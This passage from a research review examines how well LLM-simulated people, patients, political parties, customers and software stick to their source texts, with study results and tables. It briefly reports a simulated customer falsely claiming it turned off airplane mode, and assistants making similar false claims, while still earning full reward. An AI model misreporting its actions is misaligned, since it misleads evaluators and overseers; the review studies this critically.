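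Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, which partly overlap with the eight above:

- The twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
- They relied on demographic stereotypes, and their answers were closer to those of demographic-only twins than to the real people's.
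- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- They leaned in particular directions. For example, they accepted hiring algorithms more readily than people did, and were more trusting of others.
- They knew too much and reasoned too well. On questions with a correct answer they tended to show perfect knowledge.

The last distortion, which also affected the psychology experiments, resembles the role-play fault of knowing things the character should not. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model had learned the published result in training.

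The two studies disagree on whether a simulation's answers are closer to the real person's or to those of a simulation with no personal information. Claude Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys agreed with the real person on 73% of GSS questions and with the simulation that had no personal information on 64%. Peng and colleagues found the reverse. A better model probably isn't the whole explanation, since Peng and colleagues saw little improvement from Gemini 3 Pro or from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the earlier answers. How well the documents match the questions probably matters more, but the studies also differ in their models, measures and source material, and no experiment has separated these causes.

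Outsiders also cannot fully repeat the Park study, because the interviews are not public. After the data collection and first analyses, three of its researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. People disagree about what such companies can reasonably claim.

A smaller study supports the idea that unfamiliar questions are harder. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed 51 office workers about how they use documents, then asked them to rate four proposed AI tools, including one that turns documents into interactive audio. They rated the tools again three days later. GPT-4o predicted the ratings, using a search step that retrieved parts of each person's interview.

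When given a person's interview, the simulation matched their exact rating 30.0% of the time, compared with 25.9% when it had only basic facts such as job title and 25.6% when it had no information. These differences were not statistically significant. When people were retested, they matched their own earlier ratings 44.6% of the time. The interviews covered the participants' work in detail, but the participants had to form an opinion of a new product on the spot.

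The group results were better. Without personal information, the model gave almost every tool a 6 out of 7. With interviews, the overall mix of ratings was close to the human one, although the low ratings often belonged to the wrong people. Wang and Siu conclude that such simulations may be good enough for early screening of ideas, but the simulated participants' written answers give reason for caution even there. About 30% of the real participants rejected the audio tool outright, with remarks such as "I would not use this", while only one simulated participant came close. The simulated answers would have shown a product team which features people cared about, but not how many people did not want the product.

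### What people say in their own words

Multiple-choice scores are little help in detecting invented biographical detail, because choosing an option leaves no room for it. For example, an agent simulating the participant who had been on disability for 17 years is marked correct if it answers "no" to a question about having a supervisor. Asked in conversation why it no longer works, the same agent might say that it hurt its back in a warehouse, had two operations and misses its old workmates. If the transcript mentions none of this, the agent has made three unsupported statements about a real person, without any effect on its survey score.

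*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing free-form speech. The researchers collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, an average of 11.5 hours per person, and divided them into questions and answers. For 100 of these people, GPT-4.1 received material from the older interviews and answered questions from the most recent ones. Three judge models compared each reply with a summary of facts from the recent interviews and labelled the reply as supported, contradicted or neither.

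| Material in the prompt | Replies that contradict known facts (three judges) | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 7.1%, 19.9%, 16.3% | 85.9% |
| Wikipedia profile | 6.3%, 20.1%, 16.2% | 86.0% |
| 100 relevant answers from interviews | 6.3%, 14.9%, 12.6% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 answers from interviews | 5.7%, 12.4%, 10.4% | 89.3% |

Given only a famous person's name, the model answered 86% of multiple-choice questions about that person correctly, but two of the three judges still found contradictions in about one in six or more of its free-form replies. The interviews reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. The rates reported by the judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) differ by a factor of two or more, so comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single figure.

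The model probably invents things more often than even the highest of these rates suggests, because an invented detail that the summary does not cover, such as a grandmother who taught a musician the piano, does not count as a contradiction. Such inventions may be more common for private individuals, since the model knows much less about them from training. However, a few of the contradictions may accurately reflect what someone thought at the time of the older interviews.

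The best way to supply the interviews depends on the purpose. All three judges found that supplying 100 relevant answers retrieved by search preserved the person's personality better than supplying 1,000 answers in chronological order, while the longer record produced fewer contradictions. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model on the interviews. It learned how people talked but was less factually consistent than the models given the interviews in the prompt.

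The content of free-form replies is also hard to predict. In Qin and colleagues' study, a simulated reply earned a third of a point if it went in broadly the right direction but missed or changed the main content. The average score was just below that, at 0.324, even when the model had both sides of the conversation up to the question. The study had no retest, so nobody knows how closely people would have repeated their own replies.

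The simulated replies are also more orderly than real speech. Some of Wang and Siu's participants misunderstood the product ("I'm a little confused on how that works") or digressed to complain about people on their phones. The agents always understood the product and responded constructively, even when they had objections. These differences would not count as hallucinations, because an agent can be too clear and too polite without saying anything false.

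The participants could check for invented detail. A researcher could have the agent speak freely, divide its replies into separate claims and look for each one in the transcript. The researcher could then ask the person which of the claims missing from the transcript are true, to distinguish lucky guesses from falsehoods.

A simulated individual cannot be compared with a real person when a model has also written the life story. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) generated about 40,000 fictional interviews to simulate American voters, and compared the resulting groups with real survey data. As the stories grew longer, they began to contradict themselves. One narrator, born and raised in California, later claimed to have always lived in another state. A second model screened out such contradictions, but no real person could confirm or deny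 the remaining details.

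## Tracing what simulated parties and patients say back to their source texts

A simulated statement can match what the real person would have said and still have no basis in the document, so researchers look for a source passage for each statement. In a simulated coalition negotiation in Flanders, 29% of the provisions in the final agreements had no source in the manifesto passages that the party agents had retrieved. Audits of simulated patients usually find unsupported statements at rates below 10%, but those patients have an easier task and the auditors count differently.

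### The Flemish coalition talks

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the talks after the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Its agents played the three parties that went on to govern together: the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

Each agent got its party's manifesto in two ways, the first of which was training. A language model turned every manifesto passage into a question that a citizen might ask, a good reply that states the policy in the party's own voice, and a bad reply that argues from an opposing ideology or avoids taking a position. The agents, all versions of the 27-billion-parameter open-weight model Gemma 3, learned to imitate the good replies and then to prefer them to the bad ones. Van Mulders and colleagues added this training because ordinary chatbots are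 too neutral and agreeable to hold a party line. The training may also have made the agents less willing to admit that the manifesto has no answer, because it taught them to avoid noncommittal replies.

The second way was retrieval, in which the agent searched its own party's manifesto on every turn and up to five passages went into the prompt. The researchers describe these passages as strict boundaries that keep agents from inventing compromises outside the party's line.

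Another agent played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks. It used the N-VA model, and the researchers told it to act as a neutral broker and gave it a measure of each party's voting power. The parties stated their positions, the formateur drafted an agreement, and the draft went through four rounds of negotiation. The simulation covered 22 policy areas, and the researchers ran it three times.

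### Five kinds of provenance

To trace the provisions back to their sources, another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then read the retrieved manifesto passages, the parties' opening statements and the final agreement together and put each provision into one of five classes. The table gives each class's share of the 2,629 classified provisions, with invented examples of the Harbour Party negotiating with a partner.

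| Class | Origin of the provision | Invented example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A manifesto promise that survives intact | 40,000 public homes over four years | 43.7% |
| Diluted | A manifesto promise that a party weakens before or during the talks | 25,000 homes | 13.7% |
| Synthesised | A combination of competing promises | A levy on second homes, with the partner's exemption for farmers | 13.7% |
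| Set-up artefact | An opening statement, but no retrieved passage | A rent freeze that the party's agent demanded at the start | 6.8% |
| Untraceable | Neither a retrieved passage nor an opening statement | A housing budget of €400 million | 22.1% |

One provision in the direct class was a guarantee against forced school mergers, which the labelling model traced word for word to the N-VA manifesto. An untraceable provision set a target of spending 1.15% of gross national product on education. No retrieved passage contained that target, no party had asked for it in its opening statement, and the real agreement did not include it. Like the Harbour Party's missing budget, the target is a precise figure that makes a policy look complete.

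The last two classes together make up 28.9% of the provisions, so the retrieved passages were not strict boundaries. Some of these provisions may still have come from a manifesto, because the labelling model compared them only with the retrieved passages, whereas the agents had trained on the whole manifesto. If an agent reproduced a promise from its training and the search missed the passage, the promise would look like a set-up artefact or an untraceable provision. A second search through the complete manifestos would find such cases.

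### Comparison with the real agreement

The three parties published a coalition agreement in 2019, so the researchers could also check whether each simulated provision came true. The labelling model marked a provision as present if the real agreement contained it or an equivalent, as partly present if the scope, timing or conditions differed, and as absent otherwise. An index $G$ gives half credit for partial matches:

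$$G = \frac{n_{\text{present}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\text{partial}}}{N}$$

Over the three runs, 9.9% of the provisions were present, 35.9% partly present and 54.2% absent. The index is therefore $0.099 + 0.359/2$, or about 0.278.

| Class | Present | Partly present | Absent | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Diluted | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% | 0.256 |
| Synthesised | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% | 0.365 |
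| Set-up artefact | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% | 0.232 |
| Untraceable | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% | 0.143 |

Direct provisions scored more than twice as high as untraceable ones. Van Mulders and colleagues conclude that users can treat provenance as a warning of unreliable output before anyone knows the real outcome. Provenance is somewhat informative, but less than this comparison suggests. Deleting every provision without a manifesto source would raise the share with at least a partial match from 46% to only about 53%, and diluted promises scored barely higher than set-up artefacts.

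The gain is modest because the real agreement did not contain 47.2% of the direct provisions. Grounding worked in these cases, since the manifesto contained the promise and the simulated party kept to it, but the real parties dropped it, as parties in coalition talks often do. Because the direct class is so large, it accounts for about 540 of the roughly 1,430 absent provisions, compared with 438 for the untraceable class. The researchers attribute the absent provisions chiefly to invented budgets, deadlines and institutions, but by their own labels about 62% of these provisions had a manifesto source. The explanation fits the labels only if many of the traced provisions had invented details attached.

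About a quarter of the untraceable provisions (143 of 581) at least partly matched the real agreement. Some of these matches could be good guesses, because many measures are obvious ones for any government to adopt. Others could be manifesto promises that the search missed, or provisions of the real agreement that the model had memorised.

The index varied widely by subject, from 0.491 for education to 0.147 for finance and budget, where only 1.1% of provisions were fully present. Most partial matches named the right commitment but added a figure or institution that the real agreement lacked, so many provisions that contain an invention receive half credit. If the real agreement had the Harbour Party's levy and its homes but no costing, a simulated provision with both and a made-up costing of €400 million would score half a point.

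The index also understates the severity of some errors. One simulated provision strengthened Unia, Belgium's equal opportunities body, which the real agreement planned to wind down. Another made a means test for social housing voluntary when the real one was compulsory. The scoring marked both as absent, as it did harmless additions.

### What could explain the match

The real agreement dates from 2019, several years before Gemma 3 was released, and may well have been in the model's training data. If so, some matches reflect memorisation rather than negotiation. The model can't have recalled the agreement very well, since only 9.9% of the provisions fully matched. But even vague recall could produce partial matches, and it might do so for direct provisions as much as for untraceable ones. The list of 22 policy areas also came from the real agreement, so the simulation was given the topics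 the government would address.

A run without the manifestos would help settle this. If the same model produced nearly as many matches with no passages in its prompt and no party training, the documents contributed little. The researchers left that comparison, and the separate effects of training and retrieval, to future work. They also suggest using the 2024 manifestos. Another option is to edit one promise in a manifesto, as in the earlier tests with altered documents, and see whether the simulated agreement changes with it.

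A simple baseline is missing too. Suppose a program picked promises at random from the three manifestos and called the result an agreement. All its provisions would be direct, and some would appear in the real agreement because the parties won some of what they had promised. Without that program's score, a $G$ of 0.333 is weak evidence of how well the agents negotiated. The index also does not measure how much of the real agreement the simulation missed.

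The labels still need checking, because no human expert reviewed a sample. Qwen3.6-27B assigned both the provenance label and the label for match with reality, so any bias it has, such as matching vague provisions to almost any text, would affect both and could create part of the correlation between them. When the model labelled each run a second time, the overall shares hardly changed, but the labels of individual provisions did.

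The researchers also used the labels to decide which party had won. A party earned three points for a direct provision, two for a diluted one and one for a synthesised one. N-VA came first in every run, with 40.0% of the points on average, ahead of CD&V with 31.8% and Open Vld with 28.2%. That order matches the parties' sizes in parliament, but the design made this result more likely, because the formateur was the N-VA model and had information on each party's power. In early tests, a formateur without party training had favoured the moderate parties.

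These scores also suggest that the total of 2,629 counts most provisions twice, once for each labelling pass. If the 899 provisions in the first run were all separate, they would be worth at least 1,521 points, but the three parties' scores in a single pass came to only about 867. There are probably closer to 1,300 separate provisions, which would make the published margins of error too narrow.

### Simulated patients and their case records

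Simulated patients are easier to check against their medical records than simulated parties are against their manifestos. A record lists symptoms, drugs and past illnesses, and the patient has no reason to bargain over them. Developers use simulated patients to test medical chatbots and train doctors.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MentalHospital*, built simulated psychiatric patients from 1,193 anonymised hospital records and tested which parts of the design reduced invented details. They wrote 12 questions for each of 20 cases, so each version of the simulation gave 240 replies. Some questions were open, some asked for a particular detail such as when a symptom began, and some contained a false premise that the patient should reject. A panel of language models compared the replies with the records, and three clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which version they were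 reading.

| Version of the patient | Hallucination rate | Stated facts with support in the record | Expected facts disclosed | Realism (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record pasted into the prompt | 7.80% | 86.1% | 72.4% | 2.12 |
| With instructions on manner | 9.04% | 85.7% | 72.4% | 4.12 |
| With selective memory | 4.52% | 91.6% | 84.8% | 3.55 |
| With both | 3.08% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 4.17 |

The instructions on manner describe how this patient presents symptoms, based on the mental state examination in the record. The selective memory divides the record into topics and gives the model only the current one. For example, when the doctor asks about sleep, the model answers from the material on sleep.

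A more lifelike manner on its own raised the patient's hallucination rate slightly, but the difference was about three replies in 240 and could easily be chance. Selective memory reduced the rate and led the patient to disclose more of the expected facts. So a builder may do better to supply only the relevant part of a record, provided that the program picks the right part. The patient with the whole record in its prompt was fairly accurate but got the worst rating for realism, because it tended to recite its case notes.

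Even in the best version, 6.7% of the stated facts lacked support, about twice the hallucination rate. A builder comparing two simulators should therefore check which of the two measures each developer has published.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 2,428 real visits to general practitioners. To check its simulated patients, two senior physicians compared 32 conversations with the patients' records. Half of the conversations used difficult patients, such as confused ones or ones with poor memories. The physicians judged 96.9% of the simulated patients' turns consistent with the records, and they almost always agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). If errors are independent, a 3.1% error rate per turn means that a patient who answers six questions has a 17% chance of making at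 least one error.

Reorganising the record seems to improve a simulated patient's behaviour more than its factual accuracy. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), two psychology experts interviewed two versions of the same 30 simulated patients. One version received the raw case notes and an instruction to play the patient. The other received a structured profile with a life story, a list of facts and rules on when to reveal each fact.

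| Problem noted by the experts | Raw case notes | Structured profile |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Revealing too much | 11 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Artificial expression | 12 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The difference in unsupported facts amounts to one interview, which is too little to show that structure reduces invention. The study does show that a simulated patient can keep to its notes and still be unrealistic. Most patients don't recount their whole psychiatric history in answer to the first question, and a doctor who practises on one that does learns little about interviewing.

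In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University describe a small trial of a simulated patient for testing AI interviewers. Their first version had everything in one prompt, and in pilot tests it invented parts of its medical history and then changed them during the interview. They replaced it with a version that searches a store of about 200 short memories and picks five for each question.

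Six clinicians and ten runs of an AI interviewer then questioned two such patients, each with ten yes-or-no facts on file, such as whether they had a job or smoked. The patients kept to 18 of the 20 facts across all the interviews. One patient mentioned drinking wine occasionally, although the file ruled out alcohol. The other deviation concerned past psychotherapy, which the file left unspecified. A patient described having it in one interview and denied it in two others. Shi and colleagues conclude that a case description should state what is not true of the patient as carefully as what is. The same applies to the costings missing from the Harbour Party's manifesto.

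None of the clinicians reported a factual inconsistency, but each saw only one interview. A clinician who heard a patient describe past therapy could not know that the same patient had denied it to someone else.

### Why the patients' error rates look lower

Comparing these rates with the 28.9% for the Flemish coalition would be misleading. A coalition agreement has to contain policies that no single party proposed, yet the labelling model required a source for every provision. A simulated patient mostly has to repeat facts from a short file.

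The files can be very short. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) simulated patients with depression using a US health database. A typical record in the database has about 99 features, but the simulated patients had about eight. Eight is reasonable for one visit, but a patient with so few features is easier to keep consistent than one with a full medical history.

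An automated judge found that 2.3% of the medical concepts these patients expressed were unsupported. The rate was 0.4% for cooperative patients and 10.0% for distracted ones, who had the same kind of file but wandered off the subject and needed to talk about things the file didn't cover. The rate for hostile patients was 0.7%, probably because they gave short answers. An audit that uses only cooperative patients could therefore miss most of the unsupported concepts.

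How often a simulation strays from its source also depends on the questions. Doctors usually ask about symptoms, drugs and history, which medical records contain. The interviewers in the Johns Hopkins trial had more open conversations, and one of the two deviations arose on a point the file didn't cover. A journalist questioning a simulated candidate would find many more such gaps.

Scoring rules can also hide invention. The physicians in the general practice audit had instructions to mark greetings and filler as consistent. Suppose a simulated patient speaks 20 times, with eight turns of greetings or filler and an invented symptom in two of the others. By that rule, 90% of the turns are consistent, but the figure is 83% among the 12 turns with medical content. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark of online consultations, excludes information that the record doesn't mention from its accuracy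 measure. Its simulated patient could therefore invent an entire family history without lowering its accuracy score if the record didn't mention the family.

Human and model checkers also miss errors, and both are likely to undercount small distortions. In 100 of Shawon and colleagues' conversations, human annotators found 109 unsupported statements, mostly passing mentions of things like painkillers, vitamins and headaches. The judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 76, which only partly overlapped with the human list. The researchers also planted subtle errors, such as "prediabetes" in place of "diabetes mellitus". The human annotators agreed with each other only weakly on these items (kappa 0.30), and the judge agreed with them no better.

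The same limit applies to programs that correct a simulated patient's replies before the doctor sees them. In *VeriSim* (2026), a second model checks each reply against the record and sends invented claims back with the correct facts. The system resolved 97% of flagged claims within two attempts and replaced the rest with a cautious stock reply, so no flagged claim reached the doctor. The 97% figure doesn't include invented claims that the checker missed.

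None of the audits supports the claim in *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) that restricting a simulated patient to its case profile "guarantees" that any errors in reasoning come from the AI doctor under test. If the patient invents a symptom, a doctor that reasons correctly from it can reach the wrong diagnosis and be blamed for the error. A tester should check the patient's side of the conversation before counting a diagnosis as wrong.

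### How much a simulation needs to invent

Hogan and Brennen (2024) argue in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* that removing all invention would make some simulations useless. Their example is Snow Globe, their program for simulating political and military crises. Its players can propose any action in ordinary language instead of choosing from a menu. A moderator, also a language model, then describes what happens when the players carry out their plans.

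In one game, two invented countries dispute a province. No document contains the leaders' plans or their results, so the models have to make them up. A realistic crisis also includes events that no leader ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks, and the moderator's prompt elicits these with the line "Include unexpected consequences." Hogan and Brennen call hallucination "the key to making open-ended LLM wargames work", and expect that a model that couldn't hallucinate would cause more problems than it solved.

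The paper uses "hallucination" very broadly here. A riot in an imaginary country is unsupported by the prompt, but it can't be false, since there is no real riot to compare it with. Elsewhere, the paper treats hallucination as a fault. A common reason for poor accounts from the moderator is that they include plans the players never made. The players' actual plans are in the record, so these accounts contradict their source. It is more useful to distinguish inventing details the source leaves open from contradicting details it specifies.

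The paper argues for invention but doesn't test it. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two peace-loving leaders and in 14 of 20 games between two aggressive leaders. This suggests that instructions about character affect the outcome, but it doesn't show that the invented events were realistic or that a more restrained moderator would have done worse.

The Flemish results suggest that new content can still be grounded in the source texts. No party had proposed the synthesised provisions in that form, but each one combined identifiable promises. These provisions had the highest index of any class, slightly above promises that survived intact. A builder who wants agents to compromise could therefore ask them to name the promises that each proposal combines, and reject proposals that name none.

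Simulated patients also need some details that their records lack. A patient who answered "My record does not say" when a doctor asked about weekends would not seem real. The Johns Hopkins team therefore had a language model write about 190 of each patient's 200 memories in advance. Nearly all of the patient's life is invented, but it is the same for every interviewer, and the researchers can read it before the interviews start. The model can still improvise when the search finds no suitable memory.

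One could reply to Hogan and Brennen that a simulation can invent as much as it needs if it labels what it invents. Mohammadi and colleagues label every fact in their patient profiles by its origin: the source case, an elaboration based on the diagnosis, or character detail with no medical content. The label also limits what the fact may be about. For example, elaborations based on the diagnosis may add to how the patient feels and copes in daily life, but they may not change the facts of the case.

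Labels can cover the conversation as well as the profile. Shawon and colleagues number the facts in each patient's file and have the model mark which phrase in its reply expresses which fact. The program removes the marks before the doctor sees the reply and keeps them for the researchers. Any medical statement without a mark may be invented. In a Harbour Party interview, "40,000 homes" would be marked as coming from the first sentence of the manifesto, but "€400 million" would have no mark because it has no source there.

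The model writes these labels itself and can attach the number of a real fact to an invented claim, so a separate check is still needed. The program also has to store the labels with the statements in the agent's memory. Otherwise, the agent may later defend an invented figure of €400 million as party policy.

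## Simulated users and software environments checked against their specifications

A developer testing an AI assistant that handles a shop's returns needs customers for it to talk to and an order system for it to operate. Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and building a working copy of the order system takes a lot of engineering. Developers therefore often use language models to simulate the customers, the system or both.

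Training takes even more conversations than testing because, in reinforcement learning, the assistant attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. Jain and Sandhu (2026) calculate in *UserProxyBench* that simulating customers for 1,000 tasks, with 64 attempts each, costs about $1,100 with a cheap open-weight model and $3,600 with a more expensive commercial one. Paying people to hold those 64,000 conversations would cost far more.

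The papers call the assistant under test "the agent", but this section calls it "the assistant" because the simulated customer is also an agent in the sense used so far.

### What the simulator receives

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a family of customer-service tests. The simulated customer receives a description of who they are, what they know, what they don't know and what they want, along with general rules, such as waiting for the assistant to ask before giving information. The assistant sees none of this. It has the company's policy and a set of tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, including a switch for the phone's airplane mode.

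In τ-bench, an ordinary program runs the tools. In other projects, a language model simulates the tools, and the amount of information it receives varies widely. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model descriptions of the tools, the company's rules and one example conversation, but no database. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives it all the stored data and the program code.

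These specifications are more exact than a manifesto or a life story, so a checker often doesn't need to know how a real customer would behave to tell whether the simulator followed its specification.

### Customers who say too much

Jain and Sandhu had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from telecom, airlines, retail and banking, always with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria from the customer's instructions, and a second model reviewed the criteria. Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer.

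The customer passes only by meeting every criterion. If $c_{ij}$ is criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, then

$$f_i = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{c_{ij}\text{ passes}\}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so one failure makes $f_i$ zero, just as one unsupported claim makes a whole reply fail in FACTS Grounding.

| Model playing the customer | Assistant's success | Customer met every criterion | Cost per conversation |
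|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The same assistant's success rate varied by 15.2 points depending on which of the seven simulators played the customer. GPT-5.4 mini accounts for half of that spread, and the other six simulators are within 7.6 points of one another. Some of the difference is chance, because each simulator attempted each task only once, but a developer comparing two assistants could easily mistake a gap of this size for a real improvement.

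The assistant's success is also weak evidence that the customer behaved correctly. In 24.4% of the conversations where the assistant succeeded, the customer had broken its instructions. In one telecom task, Gemma-26B, playing the customer, announced, "I'm turning off this Airplane Mode now", and reported that it had waited a bit. It had not used the switch, and the phone was still in airplane mode, but the assistant earned full reward. Assistants made the same kind of false claim in the cases described earlier.

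The most common fault was giving the assistant information too early, which happened 480 times. Qwen3.6-35B opened one call with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," although its rules required it to wait until asked. Simulated customers abandoned or changed their goal less often, in 134 cases, but this cut the assistant's success rate by 52 points on average. Early disclosure changed the rate by only 4 points, and in many of the comparisons the assistant did slightly better with it.

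Reward is therefore nearly useless for finding the most common fault, which is the customer saying too much. But the fault does change the test, because among successful conversations the assistant made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when it occurred. In training, the reward would strengthen this shorter routine, and the assistant would get less practice at finding things out. Jain and Sandhu did not train an assistant, so the size of this effect is unknown.

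The judge model missed some faults. For the telecom tasks, a program could compare the customer's tool calls with the required ones, and it found a required action missing from 54 of 658 conversations. The judge had passed 23 of those 54 on every criterion. Counting the missed actions would lower the simulators' telecom scores by 1 to 7 points without changing their order.

A single compliance score also mixes different kinds of fault. Without the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B drops from fourth to last. A builder whose tasks don't depend on the order of disclosure might reasonably choose a simulator with a poor overall score.

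### An audit that found almost no errors

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this. The team checked 312 replies from their simulated user by hand and found that 4 (1.3%) were wrong.

The benchmark has 516 tasks in imitations of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The assistant starts with an instruction that has a missing or impossible detail, and has to ask the user about it. For example, a user wants a workout note attached to an email, but there are two such notes. The model playing the user has a short list of question-and-answer pairs. In this example, the only answer is that the user wants the note on motivation. When the assistant sends a message, the model first decides whether it matches a pair. If it does, the model gives the answer in its own words; otherwise, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself".

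Most of the faults in UserProxyBench can hardly occur in this design, because the simulated user speaks only when the assistant asks, usually holds a single fact, has no tools, and does not decide when the conversation ends.

The two studies also count failures differently, one by reply and the other by conversation. A 1.3% error rate per reply gives about a 7% chance of at least one error in six replies. Counting both by conversation would therefore narrow the gap but not close it, because 14% to 40% of conversations in UserProxyBench failed.

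The difference in criteria probably explains much of the rest. Chen and colleagues judged whether a person with the same information would respond similarly, whereas Jain and Sandhu checked whether the simulated customer had broken any written rule. Many real callers give their name and number before anyone asks, so a simulated customer who does the same could pass the first test but fail the second.

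The audit covered only the simpler tasks and used GPT-5.5 to simulate the user. Limiting what the simulator knows and giving it a fixed way to decline still looks like a good design, and it is consistent with the lower hallucination rates of simulated psychiatric patients with selective memory. The drawback is that the simulated user never changes the subject or misremembers an order.

Chen and colleagues also measured how early disclosure can affect a score. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of tasks when it had to ask the user for information, and on 78.1% when the prompt included all the user's answers from the start. The first figure counts a task as a success only if the model also asked the right questions. Early disclosure hardly affected success in τ-bench, probably because asking for a phone number is routine, while the hard part in AppWorld-UL is noticing that there is anything to ask.

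### People in the customer's place

A simulated user can follow its instructions without behaving like a customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and had 31 models play the same roles. Both groups talked to the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern the customer's behaviour: style, how much information each turn contains, requests for clarification, and reactions when things go wrong. The other two compare the assistant's success rate and the customers' ratings of the assistant. When they compared groups of people with one another, the index was 92.7. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Four models that other researchers had trained to talk like users or characters scored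 between 46.9 and 67.2.

As a simulated customer, GPT-4o used polite wording in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. Very short turns made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who gave complete information and rarely lost patience.

The researchers tried to reduce these differences by describing them in the prompt, using GPT-5 mini on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviours became closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

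The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's reward. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with a reward of 1. This doesn't prove the reward wrong, because a customer can't see the database and may leave happy with a refund that never went through. But other researchers have found mistakes in this version of τ-bench, so some of the zeros are probably wrong.

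*Lost in Simulation* examines whether the errors are the same for everyone. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the assistant never completed with a simulated customer to tasks it always completed. Their main measure is the average gap between the two kinds of customer:

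$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the assistant's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

Tasks were spread evenly over the six levels, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. The average with American participants was close, at 45.2%, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers.

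Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers picked the tasks. When a task fails on all five attempts, chance has usually played some part, and another five attempts would go a little better even with the same simulator. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although that level has only three tasks.

The assistant succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success rates was wider, at 52.1% and 33.4%. A company that relied on a single simulated customer would not learn which of its customers the assistant serves badly.

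Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or left part of it out. A developer who works through simulated failures may therefore spend time on the wrong problems.

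Both studies probably understate how much simulated users differ from real customers, because their human participants were also following a written role and had no money or holiday of their own at stake.

### Software played by a language model

In an invented example, an assistant cancels a ferry ticket. The booking program marks the ticket as cancelled, adds one to the free seats, records a refund and stores the time, then returns the message "Ticket cancelled". A model simulating this program must produce the message and all four changes. If it leaves out the seat update, the assistant can't tell from the message, but the ferry will later appear fuller than it is.

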